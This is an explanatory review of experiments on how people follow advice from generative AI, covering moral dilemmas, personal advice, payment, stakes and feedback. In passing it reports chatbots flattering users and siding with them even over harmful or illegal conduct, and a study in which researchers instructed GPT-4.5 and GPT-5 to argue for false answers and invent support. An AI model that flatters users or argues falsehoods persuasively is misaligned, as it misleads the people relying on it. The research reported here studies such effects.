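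People's doubts about their own ability better predict whether they will follow the advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how confident people were in their own planning and in a generative AI. People who were confident in their own planning requested the AI's advice less often, and when they did request it, their final answers were less similar to it. People who were confident in the AI gave answers closer to its advice.

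Both associations with the final answers were small. Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.03 and 0.02 per unit of confidence. Similarity also measures reliance imperfectly, because two planners can reach the same plan independently. But Zhang's students likewise gave more weight to advice on topics they didn't know well.

Following advice more when unsure makes sense if people feel unsure about the answers they are likely to get wrong. In the data sets that Berger and colleagues combined, most of which used classifiers as advisers, people who did worse alone were not systematically more willing to take advice. People who overrate their own ability will then tend to rely too little on a good adviser, even on tasks they find hard.

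### Answers that people can check

People should be harder to mislead when they can check an answer, but only if they make the effort to check. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Shaw and Nave gave people trick problems that were easy to check, yet those who consulted the assistant followed about three quarters of its wrong answers.

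Participants in the film experiments could check the answers against little except their memories, and they may have copied nearly all of the answers. If checking protects people somewhat from overreliance, one would expect this higher rate. But the two sets of experiments used different models, questions and procedures, so the comparison is weak. A proper test would vary only the effort needed to check an answer.

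Moral questions are an extreme case because people have no known correct answer to check the advice against and can judge only the reasons. In an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 1,269 people read advice on a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. The researchers gave some people only a recommendation and others a recommendation with a short argument, and attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser.

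People accepted the advice just as readily without an argument as with one, whichever adviser they thought it came from. *Justification optional*, the published version of the study, suggests that advice gives people an easy way to escape from a dilemma. If so, people may care more about resolving the dilemma than about where the advice comes from.

#### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

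*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than decisions about whom to sacrifice, which few people ever face. In one conflict, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish choice) to 50 (the altruistic one).

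In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Half thought it came from ChatGPT and half thought it came from a philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100). The experiment was small, so the estimate of how much the supposed author changed the effect is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

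The second experiment tested whether people considered the adviser's record. In it, 490 people answered a dilemma and then asked a live chatbot about other problems. For half of them, Landes and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. It told one person with unhelpful teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma before answering it again.

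People who had received the useless advice rated the chatbot much lower, but its advice on the dilemma moved them about as far as it moved everyone else. Judged by strategy, this looks like a mistake, because advice from a chatbot that has just given useless advice deserves less weight. However, these people could see that the latest answer made sense, and their ratings of the chatbot recovered considerably after they read it.

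In the third experiment, the chatbot always recommended the selfish choice to the 663 participants. It gave them good reasons, no reasons, or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. People who saw good reasons or none moved 8.4 points towards the advice on average, with no significant difference between the two groups. People who saw absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it.

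They could therefore recognize and reject advice that was obviously senseless. Landes and colleagues think people check only whether advice seems good enough, and defer to it if it does. People who did this would catch very few of a modern chatbot's errors, because those errors usually come with plausible reasons.

Landes and colleagues object to this deference even when the advice is good, because they think people should work through moral questions for themselves. This standard concerns how people reach a judgment, regardless of its accuracy. By the same standard, people also defer too much to human advisers, since they found advice no less persuasive when it was attributed to a human.

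#### Whether moral advice suits the listener

The content of the advice may matter more than its source. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people followed advice from an early language model when it encouraged dishonesty but not when it encouraged honesty. They responded the same way to human advice. According to the paper, this is because advice to cheat gives people a justification for doing so.

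In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice also changed people's answers more than altruistic advice did (by an average of 22 points, compared with 15). People's starting points may explain this difference. In the third experiment, first answers averaged about 25 on the scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), which left three times as much room to move towards the selfish end. If first answers were similar in the second experiment, altruistic advice had less room to change them.

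People don't seem to dislike a language model's moral reasoning once they read it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and showed no overall preference between the ones written by humans and by language models.

### Health, careers and relationships

The framework predicts aversion most clearly for advice about people's own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. All knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

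Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed the advice that happened to come up. People followed advice about health somewhat more often than advice about careers.

These are people's own reports, and some may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The high figure in the hobby group suggests that many people will say they followed a suggestion when little depends on it. Some of the advice may also have matched what people already intended to do, so someone who already planned to exercise more could truthfully say they had followed advice to do so.

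Luettgau and colleagues report no sign of algorithm aversion. Most participants said they had acted on the AI's personal advice, so any reluctance to take it was too weak to stop them. But the experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have followed a friend or a doctor more often.

#### Did they follow it too much?

People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group.

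People may have been right to follow the advice even though it brought no lasting benefit. Sensible career advice may not make anyone happier within three weeks, and the study had no comparison group that went without a conversation. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked well-being advice from language models above the top-voted answers on Reddit, and they ranked GPT-4o's advice above GPT-5's on nearly every measure.

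The advice was also unlikely to do much harm. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. About 1 per cent of participants would otherwise have received at least one such reply.

Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people followed the advice at similar rates whatever was at stake, which they see as possible miscalibration. More than 60 per cent said they had followed advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes, and 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice they received.

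But high stakes don't make advice less accurate, and the model's harmful replies were no more common when the stakes were high. Following good advice matters more when an illness is serious. People should check advice more carefully before following it when more is at stake, but the study didn't measure how carefully they checked.

### Why the predicted aversion may not appear

Chatbots may meet the need for personal treatment because they reply to each person's own account of the problem, whereas a program that screens job applications may treat people as rows of data. When Luettgau and colleagues also gave GPT-4o people's background details and questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The increase is small, perhaps because people had already told the chatbot the relevant details during the conversation.

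Extra personal information also had a limited effect in a longer study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a survey they had filled in. Repeated use did more than these additions to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. People may therefore be averse to AI in personal matters partly because they are not used to it, in which case the aversion would become less common as more people use chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced users were more likely to follow the advice, although these users may have trusted chatbots more to begin with.

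Chatbots may also lead people to follow their advice by agreeing with them. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research by Myra Cheng and others in which chatbots tended to side with users on personal matters, even when the users described harmful or illegal behavior. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between general sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and following the advice. They did find a link with flattery, but only in a later exploratory analysis. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people judged AI advisers to be both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones, though the kind of adviser made no clear difference to their donations.

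The framework may still hold when people choose whom to consult. Most of the studies behind it compared an AI with a human, often before participants had received any advice. Böhm and colleagues found that most people chose a human expert over an AI for their next problem, even after rating ChatGPT's advice more highly. Participants in the studies of personal and moral advice didn't choose an adviser, because the researchers gave them the advice. Someone who would rather ask a doctor may still follow a chatbot's advice after talking to it for 20 minutes.

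## Whether stakes, payment and feedback correct the errors

In most experiments so far, people lost little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, and many never found out whether they had been right. They might take more care over a decision that affects their own health or savings. Researchers have tested this mostly by paying people small amounts for right answers, and some have also told people after each question whether they got it right.

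Payment gives people a reason to think harder but no information about the adviser. From feedback, they can learn how often the adviser is right, even if nothing is at stake. Real consequences may correct errors more than either, because someone who has to live with a decision, or answer for it to an employer, may look for a second opinion first.

### What a higher stake should change

It can be sensible to follow an AI that is less accurate than oneself, because doing so saves effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. Call the AI's chance of being right A and the person's chance, if they work out the answer, P. Call the cost of that effort E, and the difference between what a right and a wrong answer is worth S, for the stake. The person then does best by following the AI whenever

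A ≥ P − E / S

Suppose someone would be right 80 per cent of the time alone, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and thinking a question through feels as bad as losing 1 cent. With 5 cents at stake, the effort divided by the stake (E / S) is 20 percentage points, so the person should follow any AI that is right at least 60 per cent of the time, including this one. With 50 cents at stake, E / S falls to 2 percentage points and the threshold rises to 78 per cent, so the person should think the question through.

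If the AI is more accurate than the person, following it is both easier and better, so raising the stakes doesn't change the choice. The formula also assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Someone who thinks a poor adviser is excellent will follow it whatever the stakes, unless the stakes make them question that belief.

### Hurry, payment and trick problems

Shaw and Nave varied these conditions in their second and third experiments, which used the same trick problems as the first and an assistant that was again wrong about half the time. In the second, 485 people had either unlimited time or 30 seconds per problem. In the third, 450 people either received no bonus or earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. Those who could earn the bonus also learned after each answer whether it was right.

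Everyone solved one randomly placed problem without the assistant, which gives a baseline. The first two columns of figures cover only the problems on which people consulted the assistant.

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right alone | Right with access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 80% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 33% | 39% |
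| No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% | 63% |

The time limit made people less accurate with or without the assistant. It had no clear effect on how well they told right advice from wrong, which they did badly even with unlimited time. But among people who received a wrong answer from the assistant, the share who rejected it and solved the problem fell from about 18 to 6 per cent.

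Relying on the assistant also made more sense when people were in a hurry. With unlimited time, those who used it at least twice averaged about 50 per cent, much the same as those who hardly used it. With 30 seconds, the first group averaged about 42 per cent and the second 34 per cent. People chose how much to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Payment and feedback together made people much better at telling right advice from wrong. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from 0.3 to 1.2 (calculated from the table), while their general readiness to follow advice changed little. These values can't be compared with those from studies that recorded a first answer.

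Payment and feedback may have improved accuracy by leading people to solve more of the problems themselves. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can recognize the right answer and reject the wrong one. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on the problem people answered without the assistant, by 12 points when the assistant was right and by 15 when it was wrong. With payment and feedback, people did about as well alone as with the assistant, whereas without them they did better with it.

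The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment rather than feedback, because nobody received one without the other. The first problem could offer a clue, since payment might already have an effect there, before anyone had received feedback.

### Ten cents for a right answer

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback in the last three of their film-question experiments, in which the AI was almost always wrong. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for saying "I don't know".

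| | "I don't know": unpaid | "I don't know": paid | Right answers: unpaid | Right answers: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, with AI | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, with AI | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, with AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, without AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Experiment 4, without AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |

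On average, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from about 1 to 6 per cent, and the share of right answers from about 9 to 16 per cent. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers rose from 3 to 8 per cent, but the 3 per cent figure matches the one from an earlier experiment that had no paid group.

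People with AI still did far worse than people without it. Under the payment rules, the average participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. Participants got a reminder of the rules before every question, so they hadn't forgotten what was at stake.

Payment made people less dependent on the AI. In experiment 3, paid participants asked for its advice on 4.5 of the 6 questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones. In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and paid participants still gave twice as many right answers as unpaid ones, so some of them must have rejected it. Payment didn't improve accuracy among people without AI in either experiment, so paid participants probably weren't looking up many answers elsewhere.

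#### Why larger payments might not help

When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, people can expect to gain by answering whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, the paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that was how likely they thought they were to be right, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents per question by answering, which would have seemed better than saying "I don't know".

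The same would be true with $100 at stake on each question. The threshold stays at 50 per cent when the gain and the loss are equal, except for people who especially dislike losing money. A larger sum would help mainly by leading people to ask whether the AI deserved their confidence, which participants could check only by comparing its answers with their own memories.

The results also can't show that payment made people better at telling good advice from bad. The AI gave almost no good advice, so rejecting more of it, for whatever reason, raised their scores.

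#### Paying people to work alone

An experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows that payment can reduce reliance on good advice too. They gave 180 online workers five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, workers could choose their own answer or accept one from an image classifier, not a language model. The classifier was better than people on ten of the photographs, worse on another ten, and about as good on the rest.

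One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to answer for themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for answering for themselves on photographs where the classifier had low confidence.

| Share of answers accepted without trying | Same pay either way | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the classifier was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
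| Classifier better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| People better than classifier | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| All photographs | 51% | 13% | 20% |

(Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to some participants than to others, which may be why the totals don't match the averages of the separate groups.)

Both bonuses reduced reliance most where the classifier was better than people. Neither changed accuracy much: it was 64 per cent with fixed pay, 63 per cent with the general bonus and 65 per cent with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people.

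Some workers also collected the bonus by choosing to answer for themselves and then copying the classifier's answer. Paying staff to overrule an AI may therefore lead them to do so more often without improving their decisions.

### Larger stakes or a better adviser?

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Introzzi at the University of Milano-Bicocca, compared the effects of stakes and the adviser's competence. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw a computer-generated adviser's judgment, and could then revise their own. The study did not use a language model. One adviser was about as accurate as the participant, and the other was right 20 percentage points more often. Participants knew how accurate they and the adviser were, and learned the right answer after each judgment.

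A right answer earned either €1 or €20, and a wrong one cost half as much. People saw the stake only after making their initial judgment, so it could affect only how they used the advice. The stake changed from one judgment to the next in one experiment, with 44 people, and only halfway through in the other, with 55.

| Average weight of advice | €1 stake | €20 stake | Equally accurate adviser | More accurate adviser |
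|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes changing each time | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Stakes changing halfway | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

People gave more weight to the better adviser but hardly changed their use of advice when the stake was twenty times larger. In the first of these experiments, the larger stake made them spend longer on the final judgment (4.3 seconds instead of 3.6) but did not make it more accurate. They also gave too little weight to the adviser who was as accurate as they were, by the simple rule that equally accurate judgments deserve equal weight.

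The €20 stake was less than it sounds, because Introzzi paid participants the average of their results on the high-stakes judgments, not the total, and capped their overall earnings at €25. The second experiment had 78 high-stakes judgments, so getting one more of them right was worth about 38 cents, compared with about 2 cents for a low-stakes one. Participants ignored this difference, but the results don't show how people would treat a single decision worth €20.

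An earlier study by the same research group found too little reliance even with full information. In University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of different quality. They fell furthest short of the best possible results with the best advisers. The researchers attribute this partly to people favoring their own judgment. They also think people who accept that an adviser is better in general too often treat a particular case as an exception.

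The Berkeley students in Zhang's study also gave a language model's advice too little weight, although they were offered prizes for accuracy and got feedback after every question. So even together, payment and feedback don't reliably correct underreliance.

### Learning whether the adviser was right

Jones and colleagues ran the most detailed test of feedback on advice from language models. Their participants weren't paid for accuracy, so the effects of feedback don't depend on a bonus.

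Participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered again. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up.

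The first four conversations gave the adviser a record. It defended the right answer every time, half of the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its side:

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Never right |
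|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, whether an adviser's last four arguments had been true or false made no detectable difference to how easily people were persuaded. The apparent advantage for the worse adviser in the third experiment, 48 per cent against 38, could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the advisers with good records much more often.

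The third experiment is the strongest test because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to get feedback or not. The first two experiments ran at different times, with 123 and 128 students.

#### Feedback can also mislead

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. Among students who got feedback, an adviser's perfect record raised the share who switched from 21 to 67 per cent.

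Many of these students followed a reasonable strategy when they gave way to the adviser. In these experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The feedback had also just shown the students that two of their four confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right every time. They couldn't know that the adviser had now been instructed to defend a false answer.

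Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it more often than they gain it as they see results. This fits the questions people were unsure about, because nearly everyone followed the adviser on those anyway and a good record could add little. But in the third experiment, the reliable adviser persuaded 67 per cent of students who received feedback and 38 per cent of those who did not. Seeing that an adviser has been right can therefore also increase reliance when people have firm views of their own.

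#### Noticing errors without blaming the adviser

Even without feedback, people noticed some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, students without feedback accepted 81 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. Yet those who had heard only wrong answers were no more wary in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

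In the second experiment, students rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the adviser that was always right 3.0 and the one that was never right 4.0, so they had some idea of the difference but didn't act on it.

#### Hints, human advisers and the truth

Half of the students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The hint persuaded 17 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for the conversations. When students received feedback, a good record made the hints more persuasive too, raising the share persuaded from 6 to 25 per cent. Students may therefore have learned from feedback only that the adviser's answers tended to be right, without coming to trust it personally through conversation.

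In the fourth experiment, online participants got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser 65 per cent. These figures include questions on which they had agreed from the start. In the fifth conversation, where they always disagreed at first, the figures were about 71 and 48 per cent.

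A perfect record helped GPT-5 but made little difference for the human advisers, who persuaded 51 per cent of people with a perfect record and 45 per cent with a mixed one. Many of the advisers knew little about the questions, and their arguments may have undermined their record. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. The experiment compares a well-informed model with amateurs defending an assigned answer, and people might respond differently to an expert such as a physics teacher.

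True answers had no general advantage over false ones. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 76 per cent of people when defending the truth and 82 per cent when defending a falsehood, a difference well within chance. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they found that truth had an advantage that grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50 per cent confidence to about 17 points at 90 per cent. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who said they knew more about a subject were not.

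#### How the questions affect the rates

The choice of question explains much of the difference between the experiments. In the first two, people's confidence on the fifth question averaged only about 22 per cent, and language models persuaded 84 per cent of them. In the third, average confidence was 95 per cent and the models persuaded 42 per cent.

The questions were also unusually hard. Students got 49 per cent of them right at the start, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Someone who has no idea of the answer loses little by accepting a detailed argument, and may well gain if the adviser is usually right. A rate of 89 per cent on such questions doesn't mean that people would abandon nine in ten of their considered opinions.

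The advisers' records were also far more extreme than those of most chatbots people use. After four rounds of feedback, people can easily spot an adviser that is never right. But an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right about 66 per cent of the time, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time will do so about 96 per cent of the time. People would need many more results to tell these two apart, and they would need them for each subject on which the chatbot's accuracy differs.

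When people were unsure, feedback had a modest effect even if the adviser was right half of the time. In the fifth conversation, such an adviser persuaded 80 per cent of people with feedback and 88 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave's assistant was about as unreliable, but their participants improved a great deal when they got payment as well as feedback. Payment may partly explain why the results differ, but answers to trick problems are also easier to check than answers about physics.

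Outside the laboratory, people seldom get such clear feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's changes to their cover letter were the reason. Questions about history or relationships may never get a definite answer.

### When the matter is serious

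People tend to prefer human advice more strongly when a decision feels close to them, according to a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang and colleagues. If people acted on this preference, those with the most to lose would be the least likely to follow a chatbot's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

People who have already received advice don't clearly behave this way. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice at similar rates whatever was at stake. Introzzi's participants gave advice the same weight at both levels of stakes. The seriousness of a decision may affect whom people ask more than what they do with the answer, but the evidence comes from people's own reports and from stakes of a few cents.

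The lottery study by Maier and colleagues used real money, but it can't show whether participants relied too much on advice, because no choice of donation was wrong. It can show whether the advice changed their decisions.

Holstein and colleagues note that doctors and lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little time, which makes advice harder to check just when an error matters most. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments from 2000 by Linda Skitka and others, in which people made fewer errors from following an older kind of automated aid when they were accountable for their accuracy. Having to justify a diagnosis to colleagues may influence a doctor more than any bonus would, but the doctor may also be too rushed to check.

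In none of these studies did people who got advice from a language model stand to lose much personally if they answered wrong. The doctors in the diagnosis trials worked on written cases, and the South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in advice about someone's real cancer treatment or life savings, but they could record professionals' judgments before and after they consult a model on real cases, and compare both with what later turned out to be right. Giving some of the professionals, chosen at random, regular reports on the model's past accuracy would show whether feedback helps when the consequences are real.
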